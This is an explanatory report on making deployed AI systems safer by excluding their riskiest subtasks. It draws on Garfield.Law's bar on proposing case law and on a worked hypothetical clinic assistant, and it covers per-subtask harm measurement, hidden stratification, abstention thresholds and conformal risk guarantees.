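# Excluding the riskiest subtasks from a deployed AI system's permitted scope

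## What it means to exclude a subtask from an AI system's scope

An AI system's permitted scope is the set of tasks its deployer allows it to perform. The deployer can make the system safer by excluding a subtask, which means forbidding one specified kind of request, usually the kind the system handles worst, and allowing the rest.

The English law firm Garfield.Law is one example. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised the firm, the first it had approved to deliver legal services purely through AI. The firm's software relies partly on a large language model, and such models sometimes invent court decisions. The SRA said in the announcement that the system "will not be able to propose relevant case law", which it called "a high-risk area" for the technology.

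The system may still pursue unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* sets out the steps. The user uploads an invoice, and a contract if one exists. The software checks whether the claim is in time and whether the debtor looks solvent, then drafts a "polite chaser" for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. If the debtor does not pay, it can issue a claim, apply for judgment by default, respond to a defence and prepare the trial papers. The client must approve each step. In June 2026 the firm announced its first win at trial, over £7,000 in unpaid fees. According to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*, the system drafted four witness statements and prepared the trial bundle, and a human barrister argued the case.

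The trial papers can include a skeleton argument, which is a written outline of a party's case in which a lawyer would often cite earlier decisions. The case-law bar therefore excludes part of a document that the system otherwise drafts. The firm has also set a limit of its own. Legal Era's *SRA authorises first law firm providing legal services* notes a statement on Garfield's website that it gives no legal advice on the merits of a case. It is harder to tell exactly what this limit excludes, because the software does tell users whether they have a valid claim.

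The legal form of the case-law bar is less clear. The Law Gazette reported that the bar was one of "several conditions" the regulator made. But the firm's entry in the SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)*, which dates the licence to 14 March 2025, contains only general conditions, none of them about case law. The licence also covers probate work and appearing in court, far more than the product offers. The bar seems to be part of what the firm and its regulator agreed about the product outside the licence's published terms.

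The exclusion probably still stands. The SRA's announcement was on its website in August 2026 with the wording unchanged, though leaving an old statement up is not a fresh confirmation. Later descriptions of the firm do not settle the matter. The UK government's *Illustrative use cases for the Legal Services AI Growth Lab*, from June 2026, covers monitoring, the supervising solicitor's accountability and warnings to users, but does not mention case law.

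### Excluding, declining and reviewing

To exclude a subtask, the operator decides before any requests arrive that the system will not handle that category, including requests it would have handled well. Exclusion differs from abstention, in which the system declines a single request within its permitted scope because it estimates that its answer would be unreliable. It also differs from human review, in which the system still does the task but a person checks its output before it takes effect.

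People confuse exclusion with abstention because both end in a refusal. In The Geek in Review's *Philip Young of Garfield AI* (2025), the firm's co-founder explained that the system turns away claims that exceed £10,000, come too late or rest on a contract with an arbitration clause. Each refusal concerns a single claim but is still an exclusion, because the system applies a category that somebody fixed beforehand. The system would be abstaining if it handed back a claim because the invoice was so badly scanned that the amount could be £1,800 or £7,800. Debts of either size are within scope, but the system cannot reliably tell which amount is owed.

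An outside observer may not be able to tell why an AI system refused a request. When a Law Gazette journalist asked Garfield's assistant about its career high, it replied that it did not know the answer and pointed to the support team. Either a fixed rule or a low estimate of its own reliability could have produced that reply.

Review tends to cover a smaller share of the work as the volume grows. Young checked every case at launch and planned to move to sampling, with most of his attention on defended claims, which he put at about 2 to 5 per cent of cases. Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* reports that, after a 2025 court ruling on who may conduct litigation, he still said a solicitor checked each document before it went out. By April 2026 his view had changed. He told Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, that lawyers now rarely had to adjust the system's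 work, and that the human reviewer "might be more a risk factor than a benefit". If the firm acted on that view, it would permit outright every task it now permits only under review. The case-law bar would still apply, because it does not depend on anyone checking particular documents.

### Permitted lists and prohibitions

An operator can define an AI system's scope by prohibiting specific tasks and allowing everything else, or by listing permitted tasks and excluding everything else. Both methods can give the same result for requests the operator anticipated, but only a permitted list excludes requests nobody foresaw.

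Garfield has both a permitted list and a prohibition. The list has a single entry, small debt claims in England and Wales, and the case-law prohibition applies within it. On Garfield AI's podcast, *Litigating AI*, Young recalled that some customers had assumed that a system able to handle debts could handle other disputes, and had tried to bring them. The software replied that it could only do small debt claims. Because of the permitted list, nobody at the firm had needed to anticipate a quarrel over a fence or an unfair dismissal and write a rule against it. The case-law prohibition alone would have left the system free to draft those claims.

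The drawback of a permitted list is that it also excludes harmless work. A debt of £10,500 may be as simple as one of £9,500. This differs from over-refusal, where the system declines requests that its scope allows. In a five-star review on Xero's *Garfield* (2026), the product's page in an accounting company's app store, one customer wished that it could take larger claims. But the operator must explicitly decide to add to the list, which gives it a chance to test the new work first. The firm has named small housing disrepair claims as a possible next entry. A general-purpose assistant has too many uses to list, so its operator usually has to rely on prohibitions instead.

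### Terms for how a limit performs

Six terms describe how well a limit works and how it can fail. The figures in the examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of cases that the system answers | The system processes 80 of 100 invoices, so coverage is 80 per cent |
| Selective risk | The average loss, often the error rate, on the cases that the system answers | It gets 4 of those 80 wrong, so selective risk is 5 per cent |
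| Leakage | The share of excluded requests that the system carries out anyway | Users ask for case law 50 times and get it twice, so leakage is 4 per cent |
| Deferral | Passing an excluded or declined case to a person or another system | The unreadable invoice goes to a solicitor |
| Off-label use | Use of a drug or device outside the indications on its approved label | A doctor gives a child a drug whose label covers only adults |
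| Erosion | The weakening of an exclusion in practice without evidence that the subtask has become safe | An operator drops a ban because customers dislike it, and runs no new tests |

Coverage and selective risk are each of little use without the other. A system that answers only the easiest invoice may have a selective risk of zero and still be useless, and formulas for abstention largely trade one quantity against the other. Neither figure shows what happened to the 20 invoices that the system handed back. If the solicitor who received them made more mistakes than the software would have, the arrangement did harm despite its low selective risk.

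The term "off-label use" comes from medicine, where a label records what a regulator has approved. It does not imply a mistake, since a doctor may have good reasons to go beyond the label. For a device, the nearest equivalent to a label is the intended purpose, the maker's official statement of what the device does, for whom and in what setting.

### Four conditions for safety by exclusion

Excluding a subtask makes a system safer only if four conditions are met. The harm must lie in subtasks that people can identify, the boundary must hold in use, someone else must do the excluded work better than the system would, and the limit must stay in place until evidence justifies lifting it. Garfield's bar on case law meets some of these conditions better than others.

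The exclusion does best on naming the harm. Damien Charlotin, a data scientist and law lecturer, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where AI produced invented material. The Law Gazette (2026) reported that it held 1,598 decisions by 9 June 2026, 59 of them from the UK, and that most involved fabricated case law. That is a strong reason to single out this subtask, though the count somewhat favours the choice because an opponent can look up an invented citation and expose it, while a fact missing from a claim form leaves no such trace. When a Channel 4 documentary set Garfield against a trainee solicitor on a builder's £4,500 claim, the trainee's supervisor compared the papers without knowing whose were whose. She preferred the trainee's because they contained more information. She thought Garfield's were a decent effort but left gaps that the judge would need to fill by questioning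 the parties. This was a single test of a single claim, but thin drafting can occur anywhere in the work, and the only exclusion that would remove it is excluding the drafting itself.

Whether the boundary holds depends partly on engineering. In the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*, an interview from August 2025, Young and his co-founder Daniel Long described a hybrid design in which a conventional program with fixed rules controls the system and constrains what the language models can do. Ordinary code, with no language model involved, enforces the £10,000 limit. This is easy because a program can compare a sum of money with a threshold. Case law is harder to exclude because a debtor's defence may cite a decision, and the system has to draft a reply. The SRA's announcement gives no figure for how often excluded work gets through.

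A limit also fails when the system does not detect that a case falls under it. LawFairy, an immigration firm that the SRA authorised in February 2026, automates cases that depend on objective criteria and flags for a person those that need judgement, for example about credibility. Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs a working group on AI at the International Bar Association, told Thomas that such a system might miss facts that trigger an exception its rules do not cover. The system would then process the case as routine.

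Excluding work from an AI system's scope also raises the question of who will do it. Garfield's clients may need little of the excluded case law research, since Young says that small debt cases depend mostly on facts and procedure. When case law does matter, a client with a barrister has expert help, but a client who appears alone has to find the law unaided and may well ask a consumer chatbot. A language model would then be doing the excluded work again, this time without a regulated firm in between. Lawyers may not do the work reliably either. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* (2026) notes that Pinsent Masons, a large commercial firm, had recently misled the High Court by relying on results from an AI search.

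The last condition concerns time. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* reports that in 2024 tests, two commercial legal research tools gave incorrect information more than 17 per cent of the time, and a third tool did so more than 34 per cent of the time. Language models have improved enormously since, so those rates are out of date, but the regulator still hears of mistakes. The Law Society of Ireland's *SRA issues warning notice on use of AI* (2026) cites 42 reports of potential misuse in the year to July 2026, and inaccurate citations are among the matters under investigation. Those reports reflect careless users as well as faulty tools, so somebody would have to test Garfield itself to settle whether it could now be trusted with case law. Lifting the bar on the basis of such a test would be readmission, whereas lifting it without one would be erosion. The firm's quarterly meetings with the SRA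 are an obvious place to make that decision, but the bar is not among the published licence conditions, so it could also lapse without the public knowing.

### The arguments over exclusion

The argument for exclusion is that it is ordinary engineering practice to use a machine only where it has proved reliable. Long calls small debt claims a series of "closed problem spaces" and says his team spent more time testing the product than building it. Testing on that scale is feasible only when there are few things to test.

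Limits on an AI system's scope tend to loosen over time. Customers press operators to widen them, operators earn more by doing so, and each month without an incident makes the limits look less necessary. Those months are weak evidence, though, because a system that never proposes case law doesn't show how well it would do so.

Another objection is that exclusion withholds useful help. Young cites survey estimates of between £6 billion and more than £23 billion a year in uncollected small debts in England, and argues that hiring a law firm to chase them is usually uneconomic. Claimants in that position may get no answer if the system doesn't give them an imperfect one.

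## Measuring where the errors and the harm lie

Excluding a subtask deprives users of some useful help, so an operator needs to know how much harm each exclusion would prevent. A single error rate for the whole system doesn't show this. The operator has to measure each subtask's error rate separately and consider how often users ask for that subtask and how bad the errors are.

A hypothetical clinic uses an AI assistant to answer patients' messages. The assistant handles 10,000 requests a month, of five kinds. Staff have given each kind a severity weight for how bad a typical error is compared with a mistake over an appointment. The severity-weighted harm for each kind is the number of errors multiplied by its weight.

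| Subtask | Requests a month | Error rate | Errors | Severity weight | Severity-weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 5,000 | 0.5% | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Routine renewals of prescriptions | 3,000 | 1% | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Explaining test results | 1,500 | 2% | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Dose changes | 400 | 10% | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Drug-interaction questions | 100 | 25% | 25 | 20 | 500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1.5% | 150 | | 1,045 |

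Dose changes and drug-interaction questions make up 5 per cent of the requests but produce 43 per cent of the errors (65 of 150) and 86 per cent of the harm (900 of 1,045). If the clinic excluded both, the assistant would still answer 9,500 requests a month, and the harm from its errors would fall to 145. The net reduction in harm to patients would be smaller, because whoever takes over the other 500 requests will also make some mistakes.

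Weighting errors by severity changes the order of the subtasks. Drug-interaction questions tie with appointments for the fewest errors but account for the most harm. Harm per request is the most useful figure for choosing exclusions, because it shows how much harm the clinic avoids for each request it excludes. It is 5 for a drug-interaction question, 1 for a dose change, 0.04 for explaining a test result, 0.02 for a renewal and 0.005 for an appointment.

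### From messages to a ranking

The list of subtasks should come from messages patients have sent, because people who write such a list from memory leave things out. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for language models on medical work, started with 98 tasks and had 121 after 29 clinicians reviewed the list and made 107 comments.

The closest real counterpart to the clinic's assistant is at Stanford Health Care. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses 246,588 message threads collected there over about three months. Each thread contains the patient's message, the AI's draft reply and the reply the clinician sent. The researchers built a catalogue of 59 kinds of error from a sample of 1,000 threads. A language model proposed new kinds as it worked through the messages, and a physician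 reviewed and reorganised them.

A clinic could list its kinds of request in the same way, but it should keep that list separate from the kinds of error. A rule can exclude a subtask in advance, such as handling requests to change a dose, but it can't exclude an error that can occur in a reply about almost anything, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care.

The clinic then draws a separate sample from each subtask. A random sample of 300 messages would include only about three drug-interaction questions. The assistant gets a quarter of these questions wrong, but there is a 42 per cent chance that it would answer all three correctly, and the most harmful subtask would appear to have no errors. Drawing 100 messages from each subtask makes this very unlikely. The clinic must then multiply each error rate by the subtask's true volume to estimate how many errors each subtask produces.

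Error rates from samples that deliberately over-represent suspect cases need a similar correction. In Chen and colleagues' study, a physician found errors in 57 of 100 drafts. But an automated checker had flagged half of the sampled messages, compared with only about a fifth of messages overall, so the true error rate was probably well below 57 per cent.

Grading takes the most effort, but another AI can do much of it if experts first write down what a good answer contains. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases based on real consultations between doctors. Using those ratings, their automated grader agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another. The checker at Stanford had no such ratings, and even with similar past messages to refer to, it assigned the same error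 codes as the physician in only half the cases. It also flagged more communication problems than the physician did and fewer clinical reasoning problems, so a clinic that relied on it might look for harm in the wrong place.

Counting how often staff correct the assistant is a poor substitute for grading its drafts. The drafts that Stanford's clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors each, against 0.69 for the ones they discarded. But failures to escalate care made up a slightly larger share of the errors in the used drafts. Those drafts contained only 36 errors, so the difference could be chance. It would make sense, though, because a clinician in a hurry notices a wrong name more easily than a missing warning. Wu and colleagues found that omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors in AI advice, so graders have to check what a reply leaves out as well as what it gets wrong.

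The severity weights are a matter of judgement. The World Health Organization's five-level scale runs from no harm through mild, moderate and severe harm to death. Clinicians used it to grade deliberately bad medical advice in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026). The scale ranks harms but doesn't specify how many mild harms equal a severe one. Wu and colleagues weighted mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24, after trying many combinations and choosing the lowest weights that gave a sufficiently stable ranking of AI systems. That is a sensible way to compare systems, but it isn't evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

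The clinic can check whether its decision depends on the exact weights. If it halves the weights for dose changes and drug interactions, the two subtasks still account for 76 per cent of the harm, so the case for excluding them is solid. The figure for test results is less certain. If some of those errors involved reassuring patients whose results pointed to cancer, staff might raise the weight from 2 to 10, which would increase the subtask's share of the harm from 6 to 23 per cent.

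### Why rare subtasks are hard to measure

Suppose the clinic tries a new model on drug-interaction questions and finds no errors. How much this proves depends on the number of questions. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent answers are all correct is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the error rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

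(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, the clinic can conclude only that the error rate is probably below about 1 per cent after finding no errors in 300 cases.

The clinic receives 300 appointment requests in about two days, but 300 drug-interaction questions take three months to arrive. A bound of 1 per cent on the error rate is also too loose for errors this serious. With a severity weight of 20, the harm per question could still be 0.2, five times the figure for explaining test results. To be confident that the harm is no higher than for test results, the clinic would need a bound of 0.2 per cent, which takes 1,500 error-free cases. Collecting them would take 15 months, and by then the supplier would probably have replaced the model.

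Showing that a subtask is dangerous takes much less data than showing that it is safe. If the assistant gets 25 of 100 questions wrong, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 17 to 35 per cent, and even the lower end is alarming. One month of messages is enough to justify the exclusion but far too little to justify lifting it.

Testers can work faster by writing their own questions, but versions of the same question do not count as independent cases. Wu and colleagues gave AI systems ten altered versions of each medical case and found that results within a case were strongly correlated, with coefficients between 0.5 and 0.85. At a coefficient of 0.5, a test of 300 questions made from 30 originals gives only about as much information as 55 independent questions. If the system made no errors on that test, the upper bound on its error rate would be between 5 and 6 per cent.

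Many published evaluations are even smaller. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) covered 51 messages from cancer patients. Its reviewers did find errors, but even if they had found none, the true error rate could have been almost 6 per cent.

### Whether errors fall into categories that people can name

The clinic's errors cluster neatly because somebody invented them that way. In real systems the clustering is usually weaker.

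Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, partly because 58 per cent of the questions came with an image. But a question with an image still produced about twice as many wrong answers as one without. The researchers had picked questions that made at least one model fail, so these shares don't describe everyday requests. However, *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 questions, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that are easy for people. A clinic would do well to treat messages with photographs, say of a rash or a pill bottle, as a separate subtask.

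Kelly and colleagues found that the subcategories people did worst on tended to be the ones models did best on, with a correlation of −0.64. People had the most trouble with logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the models' weakest subcategories. An operator that excludes whatever its own staff find difficult may therefore exclude the wrong work.

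Excluding even a well-chosen category means giving up many answers that would have been right. Each question in the test belonged to a family of four close variants. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failures had them on only one of the four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few problems. An operator can therefore infer little from one failure about how the system will do on similar requests.

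Legal evaluations also show that performance varies by task. Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, published its first task-by-task results in February 2025. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings, was among the hardest tasks. The only product to attempt it scored 55.2 per cent, while lawyers scored 70.1 per cent.

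Vals AI's *VLAIR* describes a later study of legal research in general, which put 200 questions to four products in July 2025. All four scored between 74 and 78 per cent, ahead of the lawyers' 69 per cent, and did well on most types of question. Scores were 14 points lower on average for questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction. These questions look like candidates for exclusion, but there were only 14 of them, and ChatGPT did no worse on them than on the rest. The type that gave the most trouble, a survey of the law in all 50 states, had only one question. The products have surely improved since, but evaluators still tend to have the least data on the categories that look worst.

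In medicine, Bedi and colleagues scored nine models on a scale from 0 to 1. The models did best at patient communication and education, with scores from 0.76 to 0.89, and worst at administration and workflow, with scores from 0.53 to 0.63. The low administrative scores are surprising because scheduling and billing seem like the safe part of a clinic's work. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because AI judges rated much of the free text for quality, whereas a billing code is either right or wrong. Administrative errors also tend to do less harm, so weighting errors by severity could reverse the ranking. In addition, 15 of the 22 subcategories have only one test each.

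Those nine models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, but the unevenness has lasted. In a later release covering 13 models, Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA* marks questions from the US medical licensing exam as saturated, meaning scores have little room to rise. The lab's *MedHELM EHRSQL* marks turning clinical questions into database queries as not yet saturated.

Such tests are necessary even when a model has a good general reputation. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), the journal version of Bedi and colleagues' work, found that Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked in the 86th percentile on general benchmarks but in the 44th on medical ones.

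### Groups that nobody has labelled

Measuring by subtask can reveal harm only in the categories on the list. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of what it can miss, in a model that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The model scored 0.87 overall, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. But a radiologist who reviewed the cases it had missed noticed that many lacked a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model scored 0.94 on patients with a drain and only 0.77 on patients without one.

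This did not show in the average because 80 per cent of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain. Patients without a drain have not yet been treated, and their lives may be in danger. Excluding them from the tool's scope would have been little use, because finding untreated patients is most of the tool's purpose.

The researchers described three ways to look for such groups. Experts can label likely subgroups in advance, but this finds only the ones they think of. For hip fractures, it showed that a model detected 98 per cent of fractures overall but only 90 per cent of the subtle ones. Someone can also read through the errors and look for a pattern, as the radiologist did, but may miss a rare one. Finally, a program can cluster the cases by how the model represents them and compare error rates. In the chest X-rays, 84 per cent of the collapsed lungs in the low-error cluster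 had a drain, against 17 per cent in the high-error cluster. In a set of bone X-rays, the same method barely separated the known subgroups.

Later work has not solved the problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter clinically do not always correspond to the information developers have about each case. Clustering can also miss failures, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), because training teaches a network to ignore differences that are irrelevant to its task, such as how a machine took the image. If one of those differences causes the errors, the network's internal representation may retain too little information about it for clustering to detect.

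The clinic's table could hide a similar pattern. Suppose that 60 of the 3,000 monthly renewals are for patients whose kidneys have got worse since the last prescription, and that the assistant gets 18 of these wrong. The other 2,940 renewals contain 12 errors, so the error rate for all renewals is still 1 per cent. If the 18 errors are given a weight of 10, the harm from renewals is 204 rather than 60. The clinic could exclude renewals for these patients only, because a recent blood test would identify them before the assistant replied. If nothing in the message or the record identified them, the clinic would have to exclude all renewals or accept the errors.

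### When no exclusion will help

To see whether exclusion is worthwhile, the clinic can rank its subtasks by harm per request, then add up the requests and the harm from the top of the list. Giving up the first 1 per cent of requests removes 48 per cent of the harm, and giving up 5 per cent removes 86 per cent. Excluding the next subtask, explaining test results, would give up another 15 per cent of requests and remove only 6 per cent more of the harm, so the clinic should probably stop before that point. If the harm were spread evenly, giving up 5 per cent of requests would remove only about 5 per cent of it.

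The errors of GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in *Humanity's First Exam*, are spread fairly evenly across its tasks. Kelly and colleagues counted a family of four questions as a success only if the model answered all four correctly on each of four attempts. By their figures, excluding the vision tasks would give up 38 per cent of the families and remove about 48 per cent of the failures. The model did slightly worse on reasoning and language than on vision. As systems improve, their remaining errors may become harder to remove by excluding particular tasks, though this evidence comes from one model on one test.

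Small samples can also make harm look concentrated in a few subtasks when it isn't. Among 20 equally reliable subtasks, one will look worst by chance. To guard against this, the clinic can choose its exclusions using one set of graded messages, then measure how much harm those exclusions would have removed in a second set. If most of the benefit disappears, the apparent cluster was noise.

A fault that affects every subtask may matter more than a real difference between subtasks. If the assistant tends to leave out warnings, excluding dose changes will not stop it from leaving them out when it explains a test result. The clinic would then have to improve the assistant, have someone check every reply or give the work back to its staff. Before doing that, the clinic could test whether the assistant's confidence in each answer separates good replies from bad ones within a subtask.

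## Letting the system decline individual cases

An operator can keep a subtask in scope but let the system decline the cases where its answer looks doubtful. Researchers call this selective prediction. It pairs a predictor, which produces an answer, with a selector, which decides whether to release it. The selector usually compares a confidence score with a threshold, and the system abstains if the score is too low.

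The clinic could try this on dose changes, where its assistant gets 40 of 400 requests wrong each month. Suppose the assistant scores each of its replies from 0 to 1, and staff have graded a month of replies and sorted them by score.

### Coverage, risk and the threshold

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard formulas. Let f(x) be the system's answer to request x, and y the right answer. The loss ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The selector g(x) is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. Writing E for the average over all requests:

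coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) × g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Each threshold gives one pair of values. The last column of the table uses costs that the next part explains.

| Lowest score answered | Answers | Errors | Coverage | Selective risk | Monthly cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 4 | 50% | 2.0% | 1,200 |
| 0.90 | 280 | 10 | 70% | 3.6% | 1,100 |
| 0.80 | 340 | 19 | 85% | 5.6% | 1,250 |
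| 0.50 | 390 | 34 | 97.5% | 8.7% | 1,750 |
| No threshold | 400 | 40 | 100% | 10.0% | 2,000 |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Here it climbs from 2 to 10 per cent as the threshold falls. If the score carried no information, the curve would be flat at 10 per cent, because the system would decline right and wrong answers at the same rate. Researchers often summarise a score by the area under this curve, and a smaller area is better.

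Even if its score ranked replies perfectly, the system would have to decline some cases. If the error rate without abstention is μ and the target is α, the system must decline at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its requests, according to *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026). To bring the error rate on dose changes down to 2 per cent, it must decline at least 8.2 per cent of requests, or 33 a month. With the clinic's score, which ranks replies imperfectly, it has to decline 200. The same paper applies the formula to finding names in text. To reach an average loss of 0.10, a model with 72 billion parameters and an average loss of 0.24 would have to decline at least 15.6 per cent of cases, and a model with 3 billion parameters and a loss of 0.42 at least 35.6 per cent.

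### Chow's rule

The best threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a refusal. In the previous section, a dose-change error had ten times the weight of an appointment error. Suppose they count as 50 and 5 points of harm. The clinic also assigns 5 points to declining a message, because it delays the patient and takes up a nurse's time.

If the assistant's reply has a probability p of being right, sending it costs (1 − p) × 50 points on average. Declining costs 5 points whatever the reply. The assistant should therefore answer when

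(1 − p) × 50 ≤ 5, which gives p ≥ 0.9

In general, if c is the loss from declining and e the loss from an error, the system should answer when p, the probability that its answer is right, is at least 1 − c/e. This is Chow's rule, based on work C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) credits him with bringing this kind of decision theory into pattern recognition. Chow assumed that an error is worse than a refusal and a refusal worse than a right answer. If a refusal is as bad as an error, as with the clinic's appointments, the threshold falls to zero and the system should always answer.

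The monthly point total in the table is lowest at a threshold of 0.9, which matches the rule. Answering every dose-change request would incur 2,000 points for errors, and passing all 400 to a nurse would incur the same total, while declining only the doubtful ones incurs 1,100.

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 adds 80 answers, of which 7.5 per cent are wrong. Lowering it again to 0.8 adds another 60, of which 15 per cent are wrong. The break-even error rate is 5/50, or 10 per cent, so the clinic should stop at 0.9. Chow proved a general version of this in 1970. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of the trade-off between errors and refusals at any point equals the rejection threshold there.

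The system doesn't need an exact probability for every case, but it must place each case on the correct side of the threshold for answering. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) considers a penalty for refusing that is a fifth of the penalty for an error, which puts the threshold at 0.8. The system should then answer whether its chance of being right is 0.88 or 0.96. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. If replies that score 0.9 are right only 80 per cent of the time, each one loses the clinic 10 points on average, twice the penalty for declining.

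The costs may be just as hard to estimate. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of assigning a cost to a car's autopilot handing control back to the driver. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to avoid setting costs. The operator can set a maximum risk and answer as many cases as that allows, or fix the coverage and minimise the risk. If the clinic's nurse has time for only 60 of these messages a month, the threshold has to be 0.8. If its medical lead will accept no more than 5 per cent of answers being wrong, the table suggests 0.9, provided its error rates are reliable.

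### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Those error rates come from one month of messages, so the true rates could be higher. Trying several thresholds makes an underestimate more likely, because the one that looks best may do so by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how to account for both problems, and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies a similar method to language models. The clinic would proceed as follows.

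1. It sets a target, say that at most 5 per cent of answers are wrong, and an acceptable chance δ of missing it, also 5 per cent. It lists its candidate thresholds before seeing any results. Here there are five, counting "no threshold".
2. It collects a calibration set of graded replies to messages from the same stream that the assistant will face. Nobody may have used these replies to build the assistant or its score.
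3. For each threshold, it counts the answers n and the errors k among them.
4. It calculates an upper confidence bound on each true error rate. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate at which a sample of n answers would contain k errors or fewer with only a small probability γ. When k is zero and γ is 5 per cent, this is the 3/n bound from the previous section.
5. To correct for trying five thresholds, it sets γ to δ/5, which is 1 per cent.
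6. It chooses the lowest threshold whose bound is within the target. If none qualifies, the assistant shouldn't answer these messages at all.

The next table gives the bounds after one month, with 400 graded replies, and after three months, with 1,200 replies and the same observed error rates.

| Lowest score answered | Observed error rate | Bound after one month | Bound after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
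| 0.95 | 2.0% | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| 0.90 | 3.6% | 7.1% | 5.4% |
| 0.80 | 5.6% | 9.2% | 7.5% |
| 0.50 | 8.7% | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| No threshold | 10.0% | 14.0% | 12.2% |

After one month no threshold qualifies, although two of the observed rates are well below 5 per cent. After three months the clinic can use a threshold of 0.95 and answer half of the messages. Without the correction in step 5, the bound for 0.9 would have been 4.8 per cent and the clinic would have accepted that threshold. Dong and Shinnou's pseudocode tests every score in the calibration set as a threshold and omits this correction, so anyone who copies it loses their theorem's guarantee.

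There is at least a 95 per cent chance that the procedure either rejects every threshold or chooses one whose true error rate among answered messages is at most 5 per cent. This is because each of the five bounds has at most a 1 per cent chance of being too low, so the chance that any of them is too low is at most 5 per cent. If none is too low, whichever threshold the clinic picks meets the target.

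The probability refers to the random draw of the calibration set, and the 5 per cent is an average over all answered messages, so some groups of patients may have a much higher error rate. The guarantee no longer holds if the model or the kind of messages it receives changes. It also counts an error that causes a fatal overdose the same as a trivial rounding mistake.

With thousands of graded cases, a system can guarantee a low error rate and still answer most of the cases it receives. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 images to calibrate a classifier that sorted small photographs into ten classes with about 94 per cent accuracy. Their algorithm searches by repeated halving, so it tests only 13 thresholds and has to divide δ by just 13. With a target of 1 per cent error and a δ of 0.1 per cent, the classifier answered 78.6 per cent of a separate test set and got 0.92 per cent of those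 answers wrong.

### Guarantees on average

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee but needs less data. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) bounds the expected loss on the next case, averaged over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. An unlucky calibration set can therefore produce a threshold that misses the target. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the operator adds up the losses in the calibration set, adds 1, divides by one more than the number of calibration cases, and checks that the result is within the target.

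The method requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. The number of wrong answers per message received meets this condition, because a higher threshold can only remove errors. If the clinic allows 3 wrong answers per 100 messages, a threshold of 0.9 passes after one month, because (10 + 1)/401 is 2.7 per cent. A threshold of 0.8 fails at 5 per cent.

Selective risk, the error rate among the answers the system gives, does not meet the condition because it can rise as the threshold gets stricter. If one of ten answers is wrong and a stricter threshold removes five right ones, the error rate doubles from 10 to 20 per cent. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that when the condition fails, the method can miss its target by almost any amount.

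Several methods address this. *Learn then Test* (2021) treats each threshold as a hypothesis that the risk is too high and corrects for testing many of them, much as the clinic did above. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, instead measures how much the chosen threshold shifts when one calibration case is removed, and tightens the target accordingly. He tested this on an image classifier with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90 per cent, where the adjustment was only 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy was slightly above the target with the adjustment and slightly below without it, while *Learn then Test* declined many more images than necessary.

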